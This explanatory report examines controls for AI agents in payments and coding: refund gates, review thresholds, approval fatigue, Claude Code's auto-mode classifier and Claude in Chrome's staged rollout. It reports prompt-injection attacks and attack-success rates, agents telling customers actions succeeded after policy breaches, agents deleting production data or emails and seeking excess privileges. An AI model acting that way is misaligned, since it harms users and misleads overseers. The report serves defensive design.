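| Outcome | What happens | When the $3,000 invoice might get it |
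| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-execute | The payment goes out | It matches the purchase order and the supplier's usual account |
| Observe | The payment goes out with a flag for monitoring | It matches, but arrived two weeks earlier than usual |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person | The supplier's account number changed last week |
| Deny | The payment doesn't go out | The supplier isn't on the customer's list |

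Whatever the outcome, the audit log records the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the reason for the outcome and the time each stage took. The log is append-only, so the bank cannot rewrite old entries.

A bank should use "observe" sparingly for payments. It can correct a flagged report the next morning, but it may be unable to recover money sent to a fraudster if it doesn't act until after the weekend.

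Escalation also has a weakness if the agent can edit a request after a person approves it. Once $3,000 is approved for the packaging supplier, the agent could send $30,000 or pay somebody else. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* reports that finance chiefs are tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account. It also describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment.

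SAFR acknowledges that the envelope is vulnerable because the agent writes it. Someone who plants instructions in an invoice could lead the agent to submit a false but consistent account of its checks. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests. His company, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound. Better still, the gate can fetch the purchase order and the supplier's account number itself instead of relying on the agent for them.

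In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) propose a stricter division, in which a model can work out what the customer wants and plan the payment, but deterministic rules should authorise and settle it. They argue that turning down a model's randomness still doesn't guarantee a reproducible result for each transaction.

SAFR's probabilistic controls are in tension with this because they can help decide whether a payment goes out. The two approaches are compatible if a probabilistic control can only make the outcome stricter. For example, a model could change "auto-execute" to "escalate" if it classified an invoice as suspicious, but it couldn't overturn a "deny" by classifying the invoice as legitimate.

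### What the SAFR trials reported

SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a law firm's briefing, nevertheless advises companies to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier MAS frameworks on AI also began as voluntary guidance. That is a prediction, but MAS is preparing separate AI risk management guidelines, and it confirmed to Parliament in August that they cover agents. A bank in Singapore can reject SAFR's design but should still expect questions about how it controls its agents.

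Companies have applied SAFR in three areas. Only one involves moving money, with agents carrying out routine payments and treasury transactions within set limits. In the other two, agents review documents or draft material for clients.

*MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026) says the reported benefits include greater efficiency and "faster and more consistent compliance review". Published accounts of the trials don't quantify these benefits or report how many wrong payments the checkpoint stopped, how many correct ones it delayed, or how long people took to answer escalations.

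SAFR's audit log would contain some of this, including the outcomes and waiting times, but someone would still have to determine afterwards which payments were wrong. According to A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control*, more pilots and sandbox tests will follow, so participants could publish these numbers. For now, SAFR gives a good description of the parts a payment gate needs but little evidence of how well such a gate works.

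### When a review pays for itself

SAFR also leaves each institution to set its own thresholds. For refunds, a company has to decide how large a refund must be before it waits for a person. A simple estimate compares what a review saves with what it costs, using four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that a refund the agent proposes is wrong.
- *L* is the money the company would lose and not recover if that refund went out.
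- *r* is the share of wrong refunds that a reviewer catches.
- *c* is the cost of one review.

Without a review, the company loses *p × L* per refund on average. A reviewer prevents a share *r* of that loss, so a review pays for itself when

*r × p × L > c*, which is the same as *L > c / (r × p)*

If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers catch 80% of its errors and a review costs $2, the threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 0.01), or $250. In 1,000 refunds of $250 each, ten are wrong and the reviewer catches eight, which saves $2,000, the same amount it costs to review all 1,000. Review saves more than it costs only for refunds above $250.

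The threshold applies to the unrecovered loss, which may differ from the size of the refund. If the company usually gets back half of a wrong refund, a $500 refund corresponds to a $250 loss. After a wrong charge, the company can return the money but may still lose the customer, so *L* should include the business that customer would have brought.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, as a few changes to the example show:

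| Change to the example | Review pays above |
| --- | --- |
| None | $250 |
| The agent is wrong 0.1% of the time | $2,500 |
| The agent is wrong 5% of the time | $50 |
| The reviewer catches only 40% of errors | $500 |
| A review costs $10 | $1,250 |

The fourth row can mislead because the formula only compares reviewing a refund with paying it unreviewed. When reviewers miss more errors, as they may when they approve almost everything, each review is worth less, so the formula produces a lower number of reviews. The company could also improve the reviews or stop the agent from issuing refunds of that size.

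The cost of a review, *c*, should include the reviewer's wages, the customer's longer wait, and the correct refunds that reviewers sometimes reject. If a wrongly rejected refund costs the company $50 and this happens in one review out of a hundred, it adds $0.50 to *c* and raises the threshold to about $313.

A company usually doesn't know *p* before launch, but it can estimate *p* while the agent only drafts refunds, and should do so separately for each type of claim. If the agent is wrong on 0.1% of returns that the warehouse has logged, but on 10% of claims that a parcel never arrived, the thresholds are $2,500 and $25. A single threshold based on the average error rate would send too many returns to reviewers and too few missing-parcel claims.

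The estimate should also count only refunds that have passed the coded gate. If the gate removes half of the errors, *p* falls from 1% to 0.5% and the threshold doubles to $500. A coded check costs almost nothing to run, so it makes sense to run it before paying a person to review the remaining refunds.

### Why small payments need a running total

The formula applies to one refund at a time. With a $250 threshold, an agent could pay the same person forty refunds of $249, or $9,960 in total, without a reviewer seeing any of them. The company therefore also needs cumulative caps, which limit the total paid out over a given period.

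Caps matter even when nobody is trying to cheat, because an agent's errors are often correlated. Imagine a shop whose agent correctly pays 1,000 refunds a day, each for $100. In one version, it also pays about ten wrong refunds a day, for unrelated reasons. The shop loses about $1,000 a day and rarely more than $2,000. In another version, the agent makes no mistakes for almost three years. Then someone rewords the returns policy, the agent misreads it, and in one day it refunds 10,000 customers who are owed nothing.

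Each version costs the shop about $1 million over 1,000 days, and about 1% of refunds are wrong in each. Under the formula, reviewing $100 refunds isn't worthwhile in either version. But in the second, the shop loses the whole $1 million in one day. A cap of $150,000 a day on refunds would have reduced that loss to about $136,000, assuming the wrong refunds were spread evenly among the correct ones. The agent pays out $100,000 on an ordinary day, so the cap leaves room for busy days.

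Davidovic and Tourpe worry that many agents across a market could react in the same way. The same thing can happen inside one company, because every customer may be talking to the same model with the same instructions. Twenty employees would be less likely to all misread a policy in the same way at the same time.

An average error rate of 1% is a poor guide to fraud, since every refund to someone who makes only false claims is wrong. People who discover that the agent pays claims below $250 without review can also ask for $249, so a per-refund limit may attract false claims just below it. Reviewing a random sample of small refunds helps, because no amount is then certain to escape review, and the sample shows whether *p* is rising.

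No single cap covers all of these problems:

| What the cap adds up | What it limits |
| --- | --- |
| All refunds on one order | Repeated or split refunds that exceed the price paid |
| All refunds to one customer in a month | Repeated false claims |
| All payments to one card or bank account | One person using many customer accounts |
| All refunds by the agent in an hour or a day | A mistake that the agent repeats with every customer |

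The gate has to keep these totals itself and should reserve each refund against the cap before releasing the payment. Suppose an agent has $300 left under its daily cap and sends five $200 refunds at once. If the gate checks all five before recording any of them, all five pass. If a payment fails, the gate should return the reserved amount to the cap.

When refunds reach a cap, the gate should hold further ones for a person to review instead of refusing them, or honest customers who ask late in the day will lose out. The person should find out why the cap was reached before raising it. Refunds might triple because of a product recall or because the agent misread the policy.

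Spending caps can miss problems that build up across purchases. Thoughtworks' *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority* points out that ten individually permitted purchases can leave a company dependent on one supplier or with overlapping contracts. A cap can easily include contract commitments. If an agent signs up for a service at $40 a month with a twelve-month minimum, the cap should count $480. Dependence on a supplier is harder to express as a number, so someone has to review the agent's purchases together from time to time.

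### Coded gates at a simulated airline

The sums above assume that a coded gate stops the actions it should. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, such as cancelling a booking or changing its baggage. One language model plays the airline's agent and another plays the customer. A run succeeds only if the final booking database passes the benchmark's test.

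The agent receives the airline's policy as a document, but the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids this. The agent gets no error and may tell the customer that everything went well. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

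SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI agent to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, which let the agent cancel the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent couldn't undo the cancellation. A payment system that accepts any correctly formatted refund request has the same flaw.

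Reddy and colleagues placed four gates between the agent and the tools. Each gate checks the proposed call against the current database, without a language model, and gives the agent a reason if it rejects the call. The researchers later compared rejected calls with the correct solution for each task, pooling the results of several runs.

| Gate | What it is meant to block | Correct rejections |
| --- | --- | --- |
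| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 of 161 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 of 9 |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read in that session | 70 of 90 |
| Baggage | Mispricing free bags or removing bags against policy | 2 of 42 |

Each of the 50 tasks ran five times without the gates and five times with them. The researchers then repeated the gpt-4o-mini test with 15 runs per task and also tried a stronger model, gpt-5.2.

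| Model | Runs in each condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for gpt-4o-mini is convincing because it was almost the same in the larger repeat. It was also concentrated, as expected, in the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%.

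The gpt-5.2 result is weaker because nobody has repeated it and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 gpt-5.2 runs, so the better model still attempted some forbidden changes. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would break a refund policy.

The change in policy violations is harder to quantify than the change in success. With gpt-4o-mini, the gates rejected 132 calls across 83 of the 250 runs. Some of those rejections were mistaken, and the researchers give no matching count of violations that went through in the ungated runs. No rejected call changed the database, but these figures don't show what percentage of violations the gates prevented.

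### Why one gate did most of the work

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. It made more rejections than the other three gates combined, and all of its rejections were correct. The database already held all the information the rule needed. It probably also helped that a customer with an ineligible booking often needs only a refusal. In those cases, the database is still correct if the agent gives up after the rejection.

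One task shows why this matters for refunds. The customer gives a false time to make an ineligible booking look eligible. Across gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the agent handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with the gate, and at most once in 16 without it. The gate checked the facts in the database, whereas a firmer instruction wouldn't have helped much because the agent would still have relied on the false time.

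It is uncertain exactly how much of the 12-point gain came from the cancellation gate. Removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered success by only about two percentage points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by three to six points, so the cancellation gate was clearly the best of the set.

The baggage gate would do serious harm in a payment system, because 40 of its 42 rejections blocked changes that the correct solution included. A refund gate with that record would turn away 20 deserving customers for each bad refund it stopped, and the company might not notice, since customers who give up don't always complain. Someone should read a sample of a gate's rejections before the company relies on it.

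A gate can be right every time it blocks a call and still let other forbidden calls through. The audit counted only the blocked calls. A company deciding whether to lift a billing block also needs to know how many forbidden calls got through.

The experiment's design leaves some doubt about how far the result extends. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, with no fresh set held back. They also didn't test whether stronger instructions would have achieved part of the gain. Success rose by 12 points on the full set, but by 30 on eight tasks they picked for being rich in the errors that the gates target. A company shown a similar improvement by a vendor should ask who chose the tasks.

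Gates didn't help in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already refuse forbidden calls. Successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, partly because a bug in the gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. If a company controls its own payment system, it should put the refund limit there. The limit then also applies to requests that bypass the agent's gate, as PocketOS's deletion would have. A separate gate makes more sense when the payment system belongs to someone else and can't enforce the company's policy.

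A rejection also leaves the customer's request unresolved. In one airline task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times. For refunds, the agent should pass the case to a person after a second rejection, which also stops it from trying different amounts until one is accepted.

### When the gate itself breaks

Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open. If a gate crashes, the software records the error and lets the call through. This was reasonable in their experiment, because a faulty gate would otherwise have blocked legitimate calls and no real bookings were at risk.

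Failing open would be a poor choice for payments. Suppose a refund gate looks up each order to see whether the shop has already refunded it, and the order database goes down for half an hour while the agent proposes 200 refunds of $100 each. A gate that fails open pays out $20,000 without checking any of it, while one that fails closed makes 200 customers wait half an hour longer.

An attacker can also break a gate on purpose. If an amount in an unexpected format crashes the check and the gate then lets the refund through, anyone who discovers this can get a refund of any size. A gate that fails closed blocks the refund when the check crashes, so the only reason to crash it is to cause a nuisance.

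Failing closed delays payments, and the delay does more harm in some cases than in others. A customer can wait until tomorrow for a $30 refund, but employees may need their wages today. If the gate breaks, it should hold an urgent payment and alert someone who can check it and pay by another route. The agent must not be able to use that route.

When a response is slow, the gate may have no record of whether the payment went out. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive two refunds. Each refund should carry its own reference number, so that the payment system can detect a repeated request and ignore it.

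A company can test this before launch by disconnecting the order database in a test environment and asking the agent for a refund. The refund should wait until the database is reconnected, and the gate should then check it again before paying, because an employee may have paid it by hand in the meantime.

### Refunds that pass every limit

A customer writes that a $90 vase arrived in pieces. The order exists, nobody has refunded it, the amount is below the limit, and the customer has made no other claims this year. The request passes every coded check, but none of them can verify that the vase is broken. The limit only caps the company's loss if the customer is lying.

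Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when current records and the details of a call are enough to decide whether to allow it, and that it doesn't suit rules that need human judgement or legal interpretation. Refund policies contain many such rules, which use terms like "faulty", "reasonable wear" and "exceptional circumstances" that don't correspond to database fields.

More evidence can let the gate check some claims it otherwise couldn't. If a customer says a parcel never arrived, the gate could look up the carrier's delivery record. For the vase, a model could examine a photo, but the customer may have taken the photo from the internet. The model's assessment is also another probabilistic judgement, so it would be safer to use it only to send doubtful claims to a person.

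A coded limit can also apply the policy correctly and still block a refund the company owes. A gate that enforced Air Canada's written rule on bereavement fares would have rejected the claim that Jake Moffatt later won. The booking would not have shown what the chatbot had told Moffatt. A customer who says the company promised them a refund should therefore reach someone who can read the earlier conversation, even when the request clearly fails the coded check.

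## When people approve almost everything

When a coded limit can't settle a request, the gate can hold it for a person to review. The refund calculations assumed this reviewer catches 80% of the agent's errors. Evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that figure can be far too optimistic.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise or say how many prompts it counted.

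### Good proposals or inattentive review

A company would see a high approval rate if its agent rarely proposed anything harmful. It would see the same rate if reviewers clicked "approve" without reading. Two imaginary teams show how little the number reveals:

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests | 30 | 100 |
| Harmful requests rejected | 30 | 20 |
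| Harmless requests rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 80 |

To tell the teams apart, someone has to know in advance which requests are harmful. In a study of 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

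Anthropic published the result while arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Participants who decided case by case did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), refusing about 60% of overreaching actions (they approved 96 of 238, or 40.3%). The tasks and prompts differed too much for a direct comparison with Anthropic's result. A company has to measure its own catch rate instead of taking one from either study. With the other refund assumptions unchanged, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors is worth paying only for losses above about $1,470, compared with $250 for one who catches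 80%.

Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped looking at prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval. Some of those users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

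Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections are probably about taste or approach rather than danger, but they show that people read plans. A plan is easier to judge than a command, although approving one doesn't determine exactly which commands the agent will run.

### A classifier instead of a person

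Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Many actions skip this review. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely, and it allows edits inside the project folder because developers can check those through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, use of outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. Users can also exempt specific commands from review.

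The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier first does a quick yes-or-no check of each action, erring towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again, reasoning step by step.

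A classifier blocks actions under more than twenty default rules, which cover irreversible data loss, sending internal data outside, disabling logs, changing the agent's own permissions, searching for usable credentials and deploying to production. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides. At Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only billing access, and the classifier stopped the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

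Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly stopped |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% wrongly allowed |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% wrongly allowed |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to a company deciding what to block, but also the least certain. It is based on about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

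In the August study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had rejected only six. Having an equally inattentive reviewer check the commands auto mode allowed would therefore have added little, raising the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Evidence from real sessions is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

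Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode. The data support using it in place of hurried human approvals, but it misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands, which is far too many to justify unblocking the deletion of a production database. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* goes further and recommends that fixed rules decide which actions need approval, with a model's assessment only as an extra input.

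### How many actions need a person

Approving fewer actions is practical only if most actions can safely run without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence on this, from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which companies use to build their own agents on Claude. It estimates that:

- 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
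- 73% had a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

Claude made these judgements by reading each call with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Anthropic's researchers checked by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but sometimes said a person was involved when none was. They therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Claude also couldn't see safeguards outside the conversation or tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

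Based on this sample, a company that held only irreversible actions would review eight in every thousand calls, but that rate probably won't apply to a support or payments agent. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, and sampling by call gives more weight to tasks with many small steps. An agent whose main job is to email customers would do something irreversible in most of its tasks. Claude's classification may also share the flaw in Dayos's first tier, since a call that grants access to the payroll folder looks reversible on its own.

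Human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic argues from such patterns that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, which rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

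Anthropic benefits when people let its agents run longer, though the interruptions suggest that experienced users are watching the agents work. Watching works well when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but it is too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

### What an approver needs to see

Even a careful person can't spot a problem that the approval prompt doesn't show. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

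A useful request shows the exact parameters, the current state of whatever the action will change, the consequences, and how someone could undo it. The PocketOS deletion shows how much a bare command leaves out:

| | In the command | What an approver needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact parameters | Delete a volume, identified by a long ID | The volume's name and project as well |
| Current state | Nothing | This is production, and it holds the live database |
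| Consequences | Nothing | Rental companies lose their bookings, and the volume's backups go too |
| Undoing it | Nothing | No undo, and the newest other copy is three months old |

The system that holds the volume should supply these facts. The agent believed it was deleting something in staging, so its summary would have repeated the mistake and sounded reassuring. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes tools that preview what an action would change before it runs. A preview can reliably list the affected records. It is less likely to show that customers will be standing at a rental counter the next morning, so somebody who knows the business has to write that part in advance for each kind of action.

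The approver also has to be able to read all this quickly. IMDA recommends short requests without long logs or raw data, and suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's chain of reasoning. That can help them spot a misunderstanding, but it also gives the agent a chance to persuade them. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on harmful actions when it was given the agent's messages and the tool results. People may react differently, but putting the facts first and the agent's reasons behind a link would be sensible.

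### One approval for one call

Tying an approval to the exact request makes sense for other actions as well as payments. Suppose Ana, the on-call engineer, approves the deletion of an empty volume. The gate should save the tool, every parameter, the state of the volume, Ana's name and an expiry time. Just before the deletion runs, the gate compares the call with that record. If the agent has substituted another volume's ID, the call doesn't match and needs a new approval. Afterward, the gate marks the approval as used so the agent can't reuse it.

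Pan and Hou built something similar into a work-order management system in which 20 of 85 tools require approval. The system saves the complete call and runs that saved version after a person accepts it, so the parameters don't change in between. It also saves which records the call refers to. The agent can ask for "downtown branch", which may match two shops, and the approver needs to know which one the system chose. Pan and Hou are reporting on their own system, and their tests don't measure how often approvers caught a mistake.

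Saving the call isn't enough, because its parameters can become wrong after approval. If Ana approves the deletion on Friday afternoon and the agent gets to it on Monday, a colleague may have moved a database onto the volume over the weekend, and the same call would now delete that too. An approval that expires after fifteen minutes makes this much less likely. Checking the volume's state again before deleting it catches most of the remaining cases. Unanswered requests also need a time limit. AWS advises that when it runs out, the system should escalate or fall back to a safe default, typically a block.

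Standing approvals undermine human review by letting similar actions through in future without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run anything in Python. Auto mode ignores such rules. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work if each one covers a specific command, kind of parameter or resource and someone can revoke it. It advises against them for higher-risk actions unless a person reconfirms them regularly.

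### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA suggests checking whether approvals still work by tracking how often people reject or modify the agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that people are rubber-stamping, and a short response time may mean that they are tired or trust the machine's suggestions too much (automation bias).

Override rates and response times can both mislead. The two imaginary teams have the same override rate of 3%, although one misses nothing and the other lets through 80 harmful actions. The rate also falls when the agent improves, and if a manager sets a minimum, reviewers can meet it by rejecting a few harmless requests. An experienced engineer may need only two seconds to reject an obviously wrong deletion, while a twenty-minute response may include time away from the request. Reviewers who know they are being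 timed can also wait before clicking without reading anything.

IMDA also proposes looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This could expose someone who approves everything, but in a team where nearly everyone does that, it is likely to flag the person who reads the requests.

A company can measure this more directly by planting harmful requests that can't run, as in Anthropic's study, and counting the rejections. If reviewers reject 120 out of 200, the catch rate is 60%, and the company can use that number in its refund formula. The planted requests should resemble the agent's real mistakes, since reviewers may spot an absurd deletion and still miss a wrong account number. The company should also recheck a random sample of real approvals, and a sample of rejections to see how many legitimate actions the reviewers stopped.

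### What the reviews cost

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of a banking customer-service agent, and tokens (the text the model processes) at 20 to 25%. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites the oversight figure in a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*.

McKinsey says only that tokens "frequently" account for that share in such a task. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey doesn't name a bank or publish its calculation, so the percentages are a consultancy's estimate for one type of work. McKinsey also expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs when a bank uses agents to sign up new customers.

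If the estimate is right, halving the cost of oversight would reduce variable costs by 35 to 37.5%, while halving the cost of tokens would reduce them by only 10 to 12.5%. That explains why companies want fewer reviews, but it doesn't show that the reviews are wasteful. Oversight's share of costs would rise if tokens became cheaper, even if the amount of review stayed the same. In McKinsey's illustration, the cost of signing up a customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30 with two to four teams of people providing oversight.

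### Fewer approvals or a named person

Fatigue is the best argument for asking people less often. AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals, and Anthropic's testers got worse at catching dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. But even early in a session they caught only about 17% of them, so cutting the number of prompts would not have been enough. The remaining prompts also have to give people a reason to stop and the facts they need to judge the request.

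Wei You Pan raises the main difficulty with removing checkpoints, which is that even one that rarely changes anything may be necessary for audit or accountability. He still thinks a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls. A customer who has lost money wants to know who made the decision, and saying that a classifier allowed it is a poor answer. People may also read a payment more carefully if they know their name will be on it, although none of these studies tested that.

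A name in a log doesn't show that anyone made a decision. If a reviewer approves 400 requests a day, she can't realistically understand them all, and holding her responsible for the one that goes wrong mostly protects whoever designed the process.

A company can keep someone responsible without requiring approval for every action if it names an owner for each rule that lets actions run unreviewed. PwC Singapore does something like this with agents that draft internal reports, according to IMDA. The owner of the use case remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight, while staff check and approve the drafts they use. For refunds, the owner would be the manager who decided that those below $250 need no review. That manager would see the monthly losses and could lower the limit.

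Irreversible, high-stakes actions should still have an individual approver for each call, who has enough time to read it and the authority to refuse. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the decision, and the times of the request and response. The log should also keep a copy of the request as the reviewer saw it. Otherwise, nobody can tell afterwards whether Ana overlooked a warning that the volume was in production or never received one.

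## A browser agent released in stages: Claude for Chrome

Anthropic took a year to move its browser agent from a pilot with 1,000 people to general release, and in that time replaced most of the user's approvals with a classifier. The agent, launched as Claude for Chrome and since renamed Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that can read the page a user has open, click, type, fill in forms and move between sites, using accounts the user is already logged in to.

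The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the agent into something it will read, such as a web page or the malicious email in OWASP's example. The model may treat these instructions as the user's. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the agent already has the user's access.

Anthropic says browsers make this worse because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry hostile text, and because an agent that can click and type has many ways to act on it. Keeping to well-known sites is only a partial defence, since a trusted email service also displays messages from strangers.

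### The pilot

The pilot began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with the agent acting for them and whose setups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

Anthropic blocked the agent from sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated content. Users could grant or withdraw access to other sites individually, and the agent asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users could also turn on an experimental "autonomous mode", which kept some safeguards for the most sensitive actions.

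Before launch, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, before the new safeguards, the agent deleted a user's emails without asking. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode, so the rates include attacks that a user who read the confirmation prompt might have stopped. The rates are also per attack, not per task, so the 11.2% doesn't apply to a user who never encounters hostile text. Anthropic hasn't published how often users encounter it. Even so, one success in nine attacks is a lot for an agent that can open a person's email, and Anthropic knew the figure before it gave any users access.

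### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) date the first five stages. The sixth is the general release of August 2026.

| Date | Who could use it | What else changed | Attack rates published with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release | 11.2% with safeguards |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs | None in the release notes |
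| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs | None in the release notes |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers, in beta | Scheduled tasks; approval of a whole plan at once | 1.4% for the model Opus 4.5 |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | Controls for company administrators | None in the announcement |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, general release | Automatic approval of actions | 0% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Fable 5 |

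Successful attacks can increase even as the attack success rate falls, if the number of users grows enough. If every user meets one attack like those in the tests, a rate of 11.2% means 112 successful attacks among 1,000 users, and a rate of 1.4% means the same number among 8,000. Anthropic had admitted 10,000 users over two months before it published the 1.4% rate.

Anthropic also tended to expand access and the agent's autonomy at the same time. In November, it opened the agent to all Max subscribers the same day it began letting them approve a plan once and leave the agent to carry it out. GovTech expanded access and autonomy on separate schedules.

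### "Much closer to zero"

The pilot announcement sets one condition for wider release. Anthropic first wanted to consider more kinds of attack and learn how to get the rates "much closer to zero", but it didn't name a number, a test or a deadline. Three weeks later it admitted ten times as many users. Anthropic may have regarded those 10,000 people as part of the same limited preview, and the condition is vague enough to allow that.

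Anthropic's later explanations varied in detail. In November, it wrote that its improvements had "informed" the decision to expand. An automated attacker that adapts its methods had succeeded in 7.6% of attempts against Opus 4.5 with the launch safeguards, and in 1.4% with the new ones. Anthropic added that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk". In December, it cited only "months of real-world testing". For general release, it published detailed results and wrote that its defences gave it "the confidence" to go ahead.

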